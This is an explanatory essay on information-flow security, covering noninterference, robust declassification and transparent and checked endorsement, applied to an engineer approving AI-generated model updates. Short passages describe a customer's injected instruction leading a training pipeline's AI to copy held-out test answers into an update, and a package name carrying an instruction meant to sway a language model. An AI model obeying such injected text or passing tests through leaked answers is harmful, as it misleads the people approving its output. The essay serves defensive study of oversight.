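# Transparent endorsement and whether humans can approve artifacts they cannot inspect

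## How does information-flow security describe an approval?

Information-flow security is the branch of computer security that limits what data can affect after a program has read it. Its controls follow the data through each copy and calculation, whereas ordinary access control only decides who may open a file. One operation in this field, endorsement, means deliberately treating data as more trustworthy than its source. A person who approves a software change or a new version of an AI model does something very similar, and the theory of endorsement can describe that approval fairly exactly.

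Suppose a company runs a language model that answers customers' questions. Every week an automated pipeline collects conversations that went badly. An AI system in the pipeline picks some of them, writes better answers and trains the model on the corrected conversations. This produces a weight update, a change to the millions of numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves. The pipeline attaches a short description and a page of test scores and sends everything to one engineer, who must approve or reject the update. If she approves it, the updated model starts answering customers within the hour.

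The update is the artifact, the thing awaiting approval, and the engineer is the approver. The author is any person, program or AI system that produced the update or could influence its content. That includes the AI system that chose the training examples and the customers who typed the conversations.

### Labels and the direction of flow

An information-flow system attaches two labels to every piece of data. The confidentiality label records who may observe the data, and the integrity label records which sources influenced it (*Language-Based Agent Control*, 2026). In the simplest version, the confidentiality label is either public or secret, and the integrity label is either trusted or untrusted.

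When a program combines data, the labels combine too. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer confidentiality label that lists the authorized readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary drawn from both. For integrity, anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Strangers wrote part of the training data, so the weekly update is labeled untrusted no matter how careful the engineers who built the pipeline were.

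Information may flow from public to secret and from trusted to untrusted. Copying a press release into a classified folder reveals nothing, and copying a verified figure into a scratch file corrupts nothing that anyone relies on. Flows in the opposite direction can leak secrets or corrupt trusted data. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic combine secrecy and trust to get four kinds of data, and describe each by what an attacker can do with it.

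| Kind of data | Can the attacker read it? | Can the attacker change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public and trusted | Yes | No |
| Secret and trusted | No | No |
| Public and untrusted | Yes | Yes |
| Secret and untrusted | No | Yes |

Data like that in the bottom row is common enough, though it looks odd. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives the example of a Unix process that has permission to write to a file but not to read it. The process can still blank out the file's first page.

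The strictest policy allows no flow against the order. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated it in 1982 and called it noninterference. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes the usual test, which runs a program twice on inputs that differ only in their secrets and checks whether an outside observer can tell the runs apart. The integrity version varies only the untrusted inputs and checks whether any trusted result changes.

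Let p be a public variable, s a secret one, t a trusted one and u an untrusted one, and let := mean "takes the value of". The program p := s violates noninterference for secrets, because anyone who looks at p learns s. The program t := u violates noninterference for trust, because whoever controls u now controls t. The reverse assignments, s := p and u := t, are harmless.

### Biba's mirror image of secrecy

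The integrity half of this picture goes back to Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security at the time aimed to prevent disclosure. A program could read data at or below its own security level and write data at or above it, so information only moved upward. Biba illustrated what these rules missed with a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but wartime logistics depends on its accuracy, so almost nobody should be able to alter it. A single security level cannot express both requirements.

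Biba therefore gave programs and data a separate integrity level and reversed the rules. Under his strict integrity policy, a program may modify only data at or below its own integrity level and may read only data at or above it. The first rule prevents direct sabotage, and the second prevents indirect sabotage by keeping trusted programs from reading untrusted data. Biba compared direct sabotage to an assault with a knife and indirect sabotage to poison hidden in food. He also proved that data at the end of a chain of programs, however long, never has higher integrity than data at its start, because each program can pass information only to an equal or lower integrity level.

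The strict policy prevents a trusted program from reading a great deal of data, as the MITRE report acknowledges. Biba considered two looser policies. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read, and only a restart restores it. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but it must itself check what it reads. Software running at the engineer's level of trust could not even read the weekly update under the strict policy, let alone install it.

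### Why there have to be exceptions

No working system can follow these rules. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer use OpenSSH, the standard software for remote logins, as an example in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*. If an untrusted user can write to its configuration file, even indirectly through a scheduled job, that clearly violates integrity. But OpenSSH also has to accept connections from strangers to do its job. Secrecy rules have the same problem, because a login prompt that rejects a wrong password reveals a little about the right one.

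Strict labels also accumulate over time. Anything influenced by a secret or untrusted source inherits that source's label, until most of the system's output is too restricted to use. Sabelfeld and Myers described this "label creep" as a reason why systems that track labels at run time had proved too restrictive. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, found it again in simulated networks of AI agents, where the loss of usefulness correlated with structural features of the network at up to 0.96. Those figures come from a simulator with deliberately cautious labelling and may not carry over to deployed systems. The paper names better system design and deliberate exceptions to the labels as remedies.

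The field has two such exceptions. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines declassification as lowering the confidentiality of information, and endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than information that has influenced it. The two are independent. The endorse operation in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of AI agents, weakens noninterference for integrity but not for confidentiality.

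In the small programming language that Myers and colleagues study, declassifying a value changes only its label. Endorsement works the same way, so an endorsed file is bit for bit identical to the file that arrived.

Exceptions of this kind give up noninterference, but they concentrate the danger in a few places. Kanniwadi and Myers prove that, in programs that pass their checks, an attacker with broad powers to read public data and tamper with untrusted data can achieve no more than a much weaker attacker who acts only at the points of declassification and endorsement. An auditor can therefore focus on those points.

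### Leaks through a branch

Labels on data are not enough, because a program can also pass information through the choices it makes. Let s be a secret that is either 0 or 1:

```
p := 0
if s = 1 then p := 1
```

No line copies s into p, but p ends up equal to s. Sabelfeld and Myers use an almost identical program to explain implicit flows. A monitor that watches the program run can miss this kind of flow. When s is 0, the second assignment never happens, so the monitor has nothing to flag, but an observer who sees that p is still 0 has learned the secret.

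A third label, the program-counter label (pc), fixes this by recording what information influenced whether the program reached its current point. Inside the branch above, pc is secret, so a checker that reads the program before it runs rejects any assignment to a public variable there. After the if-statement, pc returns to its earlier value because the program reaches that point whatever the value of s.

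The pc label also tracks trust. In the program "if u = 1 then t := 1", an outsider who controls u supplies no value for t but decides whether t changes. For approvals, this means that the artifact's content matters, and so does any influence its author might have over the decision to approve it.

### When an attacker steers the exception

Once a program contains a declassification, the worry is that an attacker will turn it to some other use. Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate this with a single line:

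```
p := u * s
```

Here p is public, s is secret, and u is an untrusted variable that starts at zero. A passive attacker, who only watches, sees that p is zero and learns nothing about s. An active attacker controls whether s leaks, because setting u to 1 makes p show s in full.

Robust declassification rules this out. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced it, and informally it requires that an active attacker learn no more than a passive one. In Kanniwadi and Myers's version, every attacker A must have a matching passive attacker A′, such that the program behaves the same to an observer whether it runs alongside A or A′. The one-line program fails this condition because an attacker who sets u to 1 can reveal s, whatever its value, and an attacker who leaves u at zero cannot reproduce that.

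A program that always publishes the whole secret s, with no untrusted variable involved, passes the test because it leaks the same thing whatever the attacker does. Robustness concerns who controls a release, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee that the release is secure.

A checker can enforce the condition by allowing declassification only of trusted data, and only at points where pc is trusted. This is too strict even for a password prompt, where an untrusted guess has to affect what the program reveals. Myers and colleagues added an endorsement operation, which lets chosen untrusted data count as trusted, in exchange for a weaker guarantee. If the example program endorses u before the multiplication, the checker accepts it, although the attacker still picks u and still reads s. Transparent endorsement, which Cecchetti and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts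 endorsement according to who could read the data. Together with robust declassification, it makes up the condition they call nonmalleable information flow.

### The engineer's yes as an endorsement

The weekly update now fits into one line:

```
if yes then live := endorse(update)
```

The update comes from an untrusted source, its author. The variable `live` stands for the model customers talk to, and it is a trusted destination because the company and its customers rely on it. Noninterference would forbid assigning the update to `live`. The engineer's approval is the endorsement that permits the assignment.

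Researchers already model human decisions in this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists human authorization among the things that can support a decision to endorse or declassify. Kolluri and colleagues' AI agent, Prudentia, can ask its user to endorse an untrusted document. If the user agrees, the system relabels the document as trusted and the agent acts on it without asking again. In their example, an email contains ten tasks, and endorsing it replaces ten separate confirmations with one.

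They use the word "approval" only for the ten separate confirmations. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, also separates permission to trust data from approval to perform an action. In these terms, a deployment decision counts as endorsement, because the engineer answers once and her answer covers every conversation the updated model has.

Prudentia reduced human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Kolluri and colleagues counted interventions on completed tasks under benign conditions, and assumed that the person would agree each time. The result is good evidence that endorsement saves people work, but it provides no evidence about how well they endorse.

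The one-line version is accurate only if two conditions hold. First, the approval must be the only endorsement between the author and the live model, which somebody has to confirm by checking the company's systems. An emergency deployment script that skips the engineer would break this condition, much as the scheduled job undid the protection of the OpenSSH configuration file. Second, the engineer's yes must itself be trusted, because it decides whether the program reaches the assignment and so affects pc. If she bases it on a description and test scores that the author could influence, then strictly speaking the author influences the decision as well as the update.

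Even when both conditions hold, the mapping does not indicate whether the update is good. An integrity label records whose influence the data carries, and so who should trust it. A careless update that a trusted engineer wrote by hand would reach the live model without endorsement, while an excellent one from the pipeline would still need it. In the MITRE report, Biba defines integrity as consistent behaviour with respect to some standard, and adds that the word implies nothing about the quality of the standard. Sabelfeld and Myers also note that a system can damage its own data without outside interference by computing it wrongly, so a full guarantee of integrity would require proof that the program is correct.

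Endorsing the update changes only its label and does not repair the update itself. Some systems use checked endorsement, which takes effect only if the value passes a stated test. Plain endorsement has no such condition, so endorse(update) does not depend on whether the engineer opened the file or could have understood it.

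## What does transparent endorsement require, and of whom?

Cecchetti and colleagues define an endorsement as transparent if whoever supplied the endorsed information could read all of it. Requiring that the endorser be able to read what she endorses is a different rule, though people easily misremember the definition that way. A system can meet either requirement without the other. In the password checker and the auction that motivate the definition, the endorser can read everything, and the attacker still succeeds.

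In this sense, being able to read a value means having the authority to observe it. An author who is allowed to open a file can read it, even if he never opens it or would not understand it.

Ordinary programming practice shows why the author of an input matters. Every login page acts on input from strangers, and programmers consider this safe because a stranger has to choose his guess without knowing the password. That assumption fails when a stranger can submit a secret he has never seen. Programmers often leave the assumption unstated, and Cecchetti and colleagues present transparent endorsement as a way to enforce it.

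### A password guess that nobody guessed

Suppose that a server T, which everyone trusts, checks passwords for a user U, whom nobody trusts:

```
check(guess):
    g := endorse(guess)
    result := (g = password)
    return declassify(result)
```

At a password prompt, the stored password is secret and trusted, while the user's guess is untrusted. The program has to endorse the guess before it may declassify the result of comparing the two.

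Whether this is safe depends on the label of `guess`. Suppose the programmer marks it secret as a precaution. `guess` is then secret and untrusted. The flow rules allow code to copy the stored password into it, because they permit data to move from secret to secret and from trusted to untrusted. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can therefore call `check(password)`, and the comparison succeeds, logging U in without U knowing the password. *Mechanisms for Provable Integrity Protection in Decentralized Systems* (Cecchetti, 2021) describes the same failure as a user supplying a pointer to the service's stored password instead of composing his own guess.

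The fault is in the `endorse` line, which treats a sensitive value as if the attacker had made it up. U influenced `guess` but cannot read it. Cecchetti and colleagues call this an opaque write, meaning that a party could have written data that it cannot read. T, the endorser, can read `guess` throughout, but this does not help, because a copied password looks the same as a correctly typed one.

The repair is to make `guess` public. The password can no longer flow into it, since that would make a secret public, and U can submit the right password only if he knows it or guesses it by chance. The endorsement is transparent even if only the person submitting the guess can read it. Cecchetti and colleagues also adapted a small web application for sharing memos, in which each login attempt carries the label of the client who makes it, so that client can read it.

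### Bidding one more than a hidden bid

In the auction, Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer whom they both trust. Alice goes first. The label on her bid records that only she has influenced it, and that nobody may read it unless she and Bob both agree to its release. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice cannot change it on her own afterwards, and broadcasts it. Bob now holds something like a sealed envelope. He prepares his own bid with the same confidentiality label:

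```
b := a + 1
```

If Alice has bid 70, Bob's bid is 71, although he has seen neither number. The flow rules permit the assignment because a and b are equally confidential and b carries only Bob's integrity. The auctioneer endorses b and then opens both bids. Bob wins by the smallest possible margin, whatever Alice offered. Robust declassification does not prevent the opening because the auctioneer has already endorsed both bids, so they count as trusted.

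Cryptographers know this attack from malleable encryption, which lets someone turn an encrypted number into the encryption of a related number without decrypting either. Nonmalleable information flow is named after encryption schemes that prevent this.

Endorsing Bob's bid is the mistake, because the bid may contain information that Bob could not read. To prevent this, the program gives each bid its owner's label, so that before the opening only Alice may read a and only Bob may read b. The assignment b := a + 1 then breaks the ordinary flow rules, because it would put Alice's secret into data that Bob can read. The unsafe version had a stricter confidentiality label, and as Kanniwadi and Myers point out, this made the auction less secure, which goes against the usual practice of choosing the higher classification when in doubt.

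An older program, which Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson published in 1990, shows who counts as an author. It picks a random bit x and shows it to H, a party cleared for secrets. It then reads a number y from H and publishes x ⊕ (y mod 2) to L, a party without clearance. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The random bit is supposed to hide y. But if H's side holds another secret bit z and sends z ⊕ x as y, the random bit cancels out:

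```
x ⊕ (z ⊕ x) = z
```

L now has z. Everyone who could have influenced a value, according to its integrity label, counts as one of its authors, and the sender of the last message may be only one of them. The label on y carries no integrity, so anyone may have influenced y, including L. H can read y but L cannot, so the program endorsed a value that one of its possible authors could not read.

Earlier languages with endorsement accepted all three programs, because they placed no limit on the confidentiality of the data that a program endorsed.

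### Checking the condition from labels

A type checker has only labels to work from, so it cannot determine who actually wrote a value. Instead, it compares who may read the value with who may have influenced it, using the voice operator, written ∇, which converts a confidentiality level into the matching integrity level. If only Alice may read a value, the voice of its confidentiality is Alice's integrity. Only Alice or parties with at least her authority can have influenced a value with at least that much integrity, and all of them may read it.

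Let an endorsement move a value from label ℓ′ to label ℓ. Cecchetti and colleagues allow it if three conditions, or premises, hold:

```
confidentiality(ℓ′) = confidentiality(ℓ)
pc ⊑ ℓ
integrity(ℓ′) ⊑ integrity(ℓ) ⊔ ∇(confidentiality(ℓ′ ⊔ pc))
```

We write x ⊑ y when data labeled x may flow to y, which holds if y is at least as secret as x and no more trusted. When a program combines data labeled x with data labeled y, the result is labeled x ⊔ y. This label allows only the readers that both x and y allow, and if one of them is more trusted than the other, it takes the lower trust.

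The equation on the top line keeps an endorsement from also declassifying. The premise pc ⊑ ℓ requires that whatever influenced the decision to endorse be at least as trusted as the result and no more secret.

The last premise enforces transparency. Its left side is the trust that the value has now. Its right side combines, using ⊔, the trust that the value would receive and the trust that its secrecy requires. The result of ⊔ is the less trusted of the two, so the value passes if it already has at least that much trust. An endorsement that raises a value's trust starts with a value less trusted than the target, so the value can pass only if it already has the trust that its secrecy requires.

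In the faulty password checker, only T may read the guess, and the guess has no integrity. The voice of T's confidentiality is T's integrity, and the target is also T's integrity:

```
none ⊑ T ⊔ T = T          false
```

Data without integrity may not flow to data that needs T's trust, so the checker rejects the program. In the repaired version, the guess has U's integrity, and anyone may read it. Public data demands no integrity at all:

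```
U ⊑ T ⊔ none = none       true
```

The checker accepts the endorsement because anything may flow to a place where nobody expects trustworthy data. This calculation assumes that pc is public and trusted. The auction works the same way, with A for Alice and B for Bob.

| Value to endorse | Trust it has | Trust it would receive | Trust its secrecy demands (∇) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that only T may read | None | T | T | No |
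| Guess that anyone may read | U | T | None | Yes |
| Bob's bid, readable only if A and B agree | B | A and B | A and B | No |
| Bob's bid, readable by B | B | A and B | B | Yes |

The last premise includes pc because a secret can influence both the value and the decision to endorse it. The other premises already prevent pc from being more secret than the value, so including it makes no difference here. It would matter if someone relaxed the equation on the top line.

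Cecchetti and colleagues built the rule into Flame, a library and compiler plugin for the programming language Haskell. The compiler rejected the unsafe step for receiving a bid and accepted the safe one. They conclude from the auction code and the memo application, both small, that the conditions appear practical.

Ren, Acay and Myers (2025), in *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference*, put the condition more bluntly: a program must not endorse secret data. Bob's repaired bid meets this condition even though it is secret from Alice, because "secret" and "trusted" are relative to an attacker, and the condition has to hold for each attacker. If Bob is the attacker, he can read his own bid, so it is not secret from him. If Alice is the attacker, the bid is secret from her, but she cannot influence it, so relative to her it was already trusted before the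 endorsement. The faulty label violates the condition because under it Bob can influence the bid but cannot read it.

A compiler cannot repeat the check for every conceivable attacker, so Ren and colleagues use a single conservative test, under which a program may downgrade only data that is at least as trusted as it is secret. Kanniwadi and Myers call labels that meet this standard "uncompromised". Anyone who can write to a variable with such a label can also read it.

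### The mirror image of robust declassification

For a long time after Biba, researchers treated secrecy and integrity as mirror images. Robust declassification broke this symmetry by making the release of secrets depend on integrity, while endorsement had no matching condition on confidentiality. Transparent endorsement restores the symmetry by adding one. A program may declassify a value only if its integrity is high enough, and may endorse a value only if its confidentiality is low enough. The declassification rule has the same form as the rule above, with confidentiality and integrity exchanged and with an operator called view, written Δ, that maps integrity back to confidentiality.

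Under the older rules, a program could make secret, untrusted data public and trusted in two steps, by endorsing it and then declassifying it. The faulty password checker does this with the guess, and the auctioneer does it with Bob's bid. With both conditions in force, the program can take neither step, because robust declassification forbids releasing untrusted data and transparent endorsement forbids endorsing secret data.

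Cecchetti and colleagues prove this for every program that their type system accepts. Two runs that differ only in a secret, untrusted input look identical to anyone who observes public data or trusted data. Noninterference therefore holds in full for secret, untrusted data, even though the program may violate it for other kinds. No approval or series of approvals inside the program can make such data trusted. The programmer has to prevent the problem earlier, by choosing labels that keep secrets away from untrusted authors, as both repairs do.

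The theorem assumes that the labels are correct. If a programmer marks data as readable by someone who has no access to it, the type checker will accept an opaque endorsement.

### Why the definition compares four runs

The type rule enforces a security condition, which has to describe how a program behaves. The condition must establish whether a secret changed how much effect the attacker had. The two-run test for noninterference is not enough, because endorsement exists to let untrusted data affect trusted data, so finding an effect doesn't show a violation.

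The product u * s from the earlier example shows how this works. Let the attacker choose u as 0 or 1, and let the secret s also be 0 or 1. The product takes these values:

| | u = 0 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s = 1 | 0 | 1 |

As before, publishing the product violates robust declassification, because the two secrets give the same output when u = 0 and different outputs when u = 1.

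Now suppose a program keeps the product secret but endorses it, with t := endorse(u * s). If s is 0, the trusted variable t is 0 whatever the attacker does. If s is 1, the attacker picks t's value. The secret therefore determines how much control the attacker has over trusted data, which violates transparent endorsement. *Security-Typed Languages* (Eilers, Matache and Rehman, 2019), notes on a lecture by Andrew Myers, shows both properties on a single square of four program states. Robust declassification compares the states in one direction and transparent endorsement in the other.

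In symbols, let t₁₂ be the record of events in a run with secret number 1 and attacker input number 2, and likewise for the other three runs. Let ≈ mean that an observer cannot tell two records apart. Leaving aside some special inputs, the definitions are:

```
Robust declassification:
  if t₁₁ ≈ t₂₁ to an observer of public data,
  then t₁₂ ≈ t₂₂ to the same observer

Transparent endorsement:
  if t₁₁ ≈ t₁₂ to an observer of trusted data,
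  then t₂₁ ≈ t₂₂ to the same observer
```

Transparent endorsement in this form covers the decision to endorse as well as the value endorsed. If a secret determined whether the program endorsed the attacker's data, the trusted records would match under one secret and differ under the other.

The special inputs make the full definition harder to use. Kanniwadi and Myers adapt an example from the 2017 paper to show why it needs them:

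```
if s = 1 then p := u1 else p := 1 - u2
```

Here p is public, and the untrusted variables u1 and u2 start at zero. An attacker who only watches sees 0 if s is 1 and 1 if s is 0, so he learns s. An attacker who sets u1 to 1 sees 1 in both cases and learns nothing. The simple comparison would count this as a violation because the attacker's input changed what leaked, even though the change only hid s from him. Cecchetti and colleagues call this an inept attack. They exclude it from the definition, along with a matching class of uninteresting secrets, which requires six further conditions on the four runs.

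As stated, each of the two properties holds only for programs that avoid the other kind of exception. Once a program has endorsed an attacker's value, that value may legitimately affect a later declassification, and the simple comparison no longer works. The combined condition, nonmalleable information flow, therefore compares runs step by step, and only where earlier exceptions produced the same results in each. Endorsed and declassified data may then affect later decisions, but data that is still secret or untrusted may not. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that every program their type system accepts satisfies the combined condition. The insecure password checker, the auction and the secret-laundering program all satisfy robust declassification but fail transparent endorsement.

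### An attacker who alters what he cannot read

Kanniwadi and Myers replace the four runs with a comparison between two attackers, a method from cryptography called the real-ideal paradigm. The real attacker has every power the threat model grants, while the ideal attacker lacks some of them. If every real attack has an equivalent ideal attack, the extra powers give the real attacker no advantage. Two attacks are equivalent if they lead to the same trusted outputs and let the attacker leak the same information.

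A program satisfies nonmalleable information flow if an attacker gains nothing from being able to maul. Mauling means changing untrusted data as a function of other data, including data the attacker cannot read. For example, Bob mauls when he sets his bid to Alice's bid plus one. An attacker who cannot maul can still write to Bob's bid, but he has to supply the number himself.

The unsafe auction fails because no number Bob could supply himself would beat Alice's bid by exactly one for every bid she might make. The password checker also fails, because an attacker who can redirect the stored password into the guess always gets in, while one who has to type a guess usually does not.

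Other restrictions on the ideal attacker give the other properties. A passive attacker changes nothing, and an incurious attacker reads nothing from the program's memory.

| Property | What the ideal attacker may change | What the ideal attacker may read |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Nothing (passive) | Nothing (incurious) |
| Robust declassification | Nothing (passive) | Public data |
| Transparent endorsement | Untrusted data, but only to values he supplies (no mauling) | Nothing (incurious) |
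| Nonmalleable information flow | Untrusted data, but only to values he supplies (no mauling) | Public data |

In this version, transparent endorsement on its own is stricter than the combined condition, nonmalleable information flow, which allows exceptions for both confidentiality and integrity. Transparent endorsement allows them only for integrity, so secrets still must not leak.

Inept attacks need no special treatment here, because in the example with u1 and u2, the passive attacker learns s and can use it to imitate anything an active attacker would see, including the result of an inept attack.

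The 2017 and 2026 definitions classify the auction the same way but differ on some other programs. Suppose the auctioneer endorses both bids under the faulty labels, ignores them and always returns 0. Bob can still maul his bid, but this doesn't change the result, so the program is secure by the 2026 definition. It is insecure by the 2017 definition, because each endorsement adds an event to the record of the run and Bob's mauling changes the event for his bid.

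Kanniwadi and Myers count this in favour of their version, since no outside observer could tell the program apart from one that just returns 0. That is a good argument for describing how a finished program behaves, but the older definition has some merit for an approval process. An organization that endorses opaque data but ignores it may later start using it, and a record of endorsements would show the weakness before it caused harm. The 2017 typing rule also rejects the program that returns 0, because the rule checks labels and ignores what happens to the data afterwards.

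The researchers checked their results with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. The code is about 5,000 lines long and leaves no step unproved. It adds one axiom, which states that two functions are equal if they give equal results on every input. The AI system Claude helped prove a few minor lemmas, but the researchers wrote all the statements of lemmas and theorems by hand.

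The central theorem is the reduction described earlier, from a powerful attacker to a weaker one who acts only at declassifications and endorsements. It covers a small imperative language with loops and branches. The weaker attacker has to supply the value himself at an endorsement, so he cannot maul, and nonmalleable information flow follows directly. If the program also has no declassification that could leak anything to the attacker, transparent endorsement follows too.

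The proofs do not cover information that leaks because a program runs forever under one secret and stops under another. They also assume that each party's powers stay fixed during a run, and that an attacker has at least as much authority to read as to write.

### The authors of a weekly update

Customers co-author the weekly update, but they cannot read it if the company keeps its model private. The engineer's endorsement is then opaque under the 2017 condition, however carefully she works.

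This is more than a technicality, even though the customer who complained about a late refund has not attacked anything. Another customer might type an instruction that leads the AI system to copy an internal record into the training data. He would then have put something into the update that he has never seen, as Bob did with his bid. If the record contains the answers to a held-out test, the update can pass that test in the same way that `check(password)` succeeds.

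Publishing the finished update so that its authors could read it would declassify untrusted data, which robust declassification forbids. The company would have to decide before the pipeline runs which information the authors may see, and prevent the pipeline from accessing anything else. A company that pools private conversations from many customers cannot do this, because each conversation is secret from the other customers who influence the same update. To meet the condition, it could train only on material that all the contributors may read, such as published text or examples that its own staff wrote and shared.

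The premise pc ⊑ ℓ also applies to the engineer's decision. If she relies on the pipeline's own description of the update, pc becomes untrusted. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that code running under an untrusted or secret pc cannot break noninterference, so approval based on the description cannot make the update trusted. Someone would first have to endorse the description, and that endorsement would also have to be transparent. None of the premises includes a condition on whether the engineer can read the update.

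## Does the approver have to read what is approved?

The 2017 typing rules of Cecchetti and colleagues imply that an approver can endorse an artifact they have no right to open, but not one they open before deciding. Cecchetti and colleagues were writing about programs and did not discuss human reviewers, but both results also apply to the engineer's approval.

### Endorsing a sealed box

Suppose Bob seals a value that only he may read. Clara, who has no right to open it, endorses it on her own authority. The endorsement leaves the confidentiality label alone, and the pc label carries Clara's trust, which is all the result requires. With B for Bob's trust and C for Clara's, the premise that enforces transparency becomes:

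```
B ⊑ C ⊔ B          true
```

Neither Bob nor Clara is more trusted than the other, so ⊔ requires only the trust that either could supply alone. The endorsement is transparent because Bob supplied the value and can read it. The calculation does not include Clara's access, so only the author's access affects the result.

| Can the author read it? | Can the approver read it? | Example | Transparent? |
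|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A public code change | Yes |
| Yes | No | Bob's sealed value, endorsed by Clara | Yes |
| No | Yes | The weekly update to a private model | No |
| No | No | Alice's sealed bid, which Bob passes on as his own and Clara endorses | No |

Even specialists describe the condition loosely. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, set out the LLMbda calculus and mention in passing that transparent endorsement stops attackers from endorsing data they can't read. In that description the attacker endorses the data, whereas in the 2017 definition he writes it.

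The order of reading and endorsing matters too. A labeled value in the 2017 calculus resembles a closed box. A program can pass the box around, or change its label, without opening it. To compute with the contents it needs an operation called `bind`, and whatever it then does with them runs under a pc that has absorbed the box's label. If the engineer opens the untrusted update and then decides, the labels combine like this:

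```
pc before opening the update:   trusted
pc after opening the update:    trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
endorsing now requires:         untrusted ⊑ trusted          false
```

The type checker rejects the program. Relying on the pipeline's description has the same effect, and reading the update itself is no better, because the same author influenced both the description and the update.

The secure password checker in the 2017 paper works in the opposite order. It endorses the guess while the box is still closed, then opens it and compares the contents with the password. The weekly update could follow the same pattern:

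```
t := endorse(update)
if good(t) then live := t
```

If the update's authors can read it, the checker accepts this program, because t already counts as trusted when the program examines it. An update to a private model still fails, whatever the order of the steps, because its authors cannot read it. The accepted program endorses the update regardless of its contents, and only the deployment depends on them. The calculus also places no requirement on `good`, which could accept everything.

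Other formal systems agree about the order. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, accept "t := endorse(u)" but reject "if u1 then t := endorse(u2)", where an untrusted value decides whether the endorsement takes place. The LLMbda calculus applies its labels while the program runs, so it has no checker to reject the program beforehand. Its endorse rule gives the result this label:

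```
pc ⊔ (requested integrity, existing confidentiality)
```

If pc is untrusted, the endorse operation runs without an error but leaves the value's trust level unchanged. Garby and colleagues need this because an AI agent may generate code from hostile text and run it, and that code may contain its own endorse operations, which this rule makes ineffective.

The protection disappears if an earlier endorsement has already relabeled the hostile text as trusted, because everything derived from it then runs under a trusted pc. To stop such chains, they add a wrapper that stamps each endorsed value with a permanent tag and halts the program if it tries to endorse a tagged value again. Human approvals can also chain, when one person approves a description without scrutiny and the next person relies on it to approve the update.

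### What reading does to the reader

As advice to reviewers, endorsing before reading sounds perverse. A reviewer who hasn't read an artifact has no basis for judging it.

Reading an artifact can mislead the approver because its author chose the words. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a software package whose name includes the claim that it is the right package, followed by an instruction to send data somewhere. If someone asks a language model whether this is the package the user wanted, the name can sway the model toward yes. A human reviewer has the same problem when a code change contains a strange line and a comment explaining why the line is harmless.

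The pc label cannot distinguish good influence from bad. The update's contents determine the engineer's decision whether she rejects it because she finds a defect or approves it because a misleading comment removed her doubts. Biba's strict policy, which forbids trusted programs to read untrusted data, prevents this manipulation but also rules out judging the update by its contents.

Researchers have tried two very different ways of keeping some judgment. Askarov and Myers let the test use the artifact and restrict everything else that may affect the result. Seip and colleagues require someone to write down the right answer without seeing the artifact.

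### Attaching a test to the endorsement

Checked endorsement, in the form that Askarov and Myers gave it, has this syntax:

```
endorse(x) if e then c1 else c2
```

The program evaluates the test e. If it succeeds, the program runs c1, in which x counts as trusted. If it fails, the program runs c2, in which x keeps its old label. While checking e, the type checker already treats x as trusted, so the test may examine it. Everything else that e depends on must really be trusted, and so must pc.

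Their example is a server that must not release new data before an embargo ends. A client supplies the request time:

```
endorse(req_time) if req_time <= now then
    if req_time >= embargo_time then return declassify(new_data)
    else return old_data
else return old_data
```

Suppose the embargo ends at 12:00. At 11:00, a client who claims that it is 12:30 gets the old data, because 12:30 is in the future and the test fails. If he claims 10:00, the test succeeds, but he still gets the old data because 10:00 is before the embargo ends. At 13:00, he can claim 12:30 and get the new data. He can still claim any time in the past, but he can no longer break the embargo.

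The guarantee compares two attacks on the same program. Leaving aside what an attacker learns from whether the program halts, the attacks may lead to different releases of secrets only if they submit different values to a checked endorsement and at least one of those values passes the check. Values that fail the check give the attacker no control over what the program releases. A parallel condition covers the attacker's influence on trusted variables, and it is the relevant one for a live model.

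The restriction on e rules out a mistake that is easy to make in a review process:

```
endorse(u) if u = u2 then p := declassify(u < s)
```

The attacker controls both u and u2. If he sets both to 5, the test succeeds and the program reveals whether the secret s is larger than 5. If he sets u to 5 and u2 to 0, the test fails and the program reveals nothing. He submitted the same value for endorsement in both attacks, but the program revealed different information, so it violates the guarantee. The same problem arises when an engineer compares an update's behaviour with expected results that the pipeline wrote, because the pipeline controls both sides of the comparison.

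Askarov and Myers also show how to translate a checked endorsement into plain ones:

```
verdict := endorse(e)
if verdict then
    t := endorse(x)
    c1, using t in place of x
else c2
```

The translation endorses the verdict before it endorses x, and does so whether the test succeeded or failed, so trust in the artifact depends on trust in whatever produced the verdict. The engineer's own reading could serve as e, with her answer as the verdict. The guarantee would then limit the author to submitting updates that she accepts, including any that mislead her into accepting them.

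The test also need not examine what it endorses. In another of their examples, a user changes a password by entering the old one and a new one. If the old password entered matches the stored password, the program endorses both entries. This test authenticates the user but does not examine the new password. Their labels mark the new password as secret and untrusted, so the 2017 rule would not allow the program to endorse it. Checked endorsement thus requires neither the author nor the approver to be able to read the artifact.

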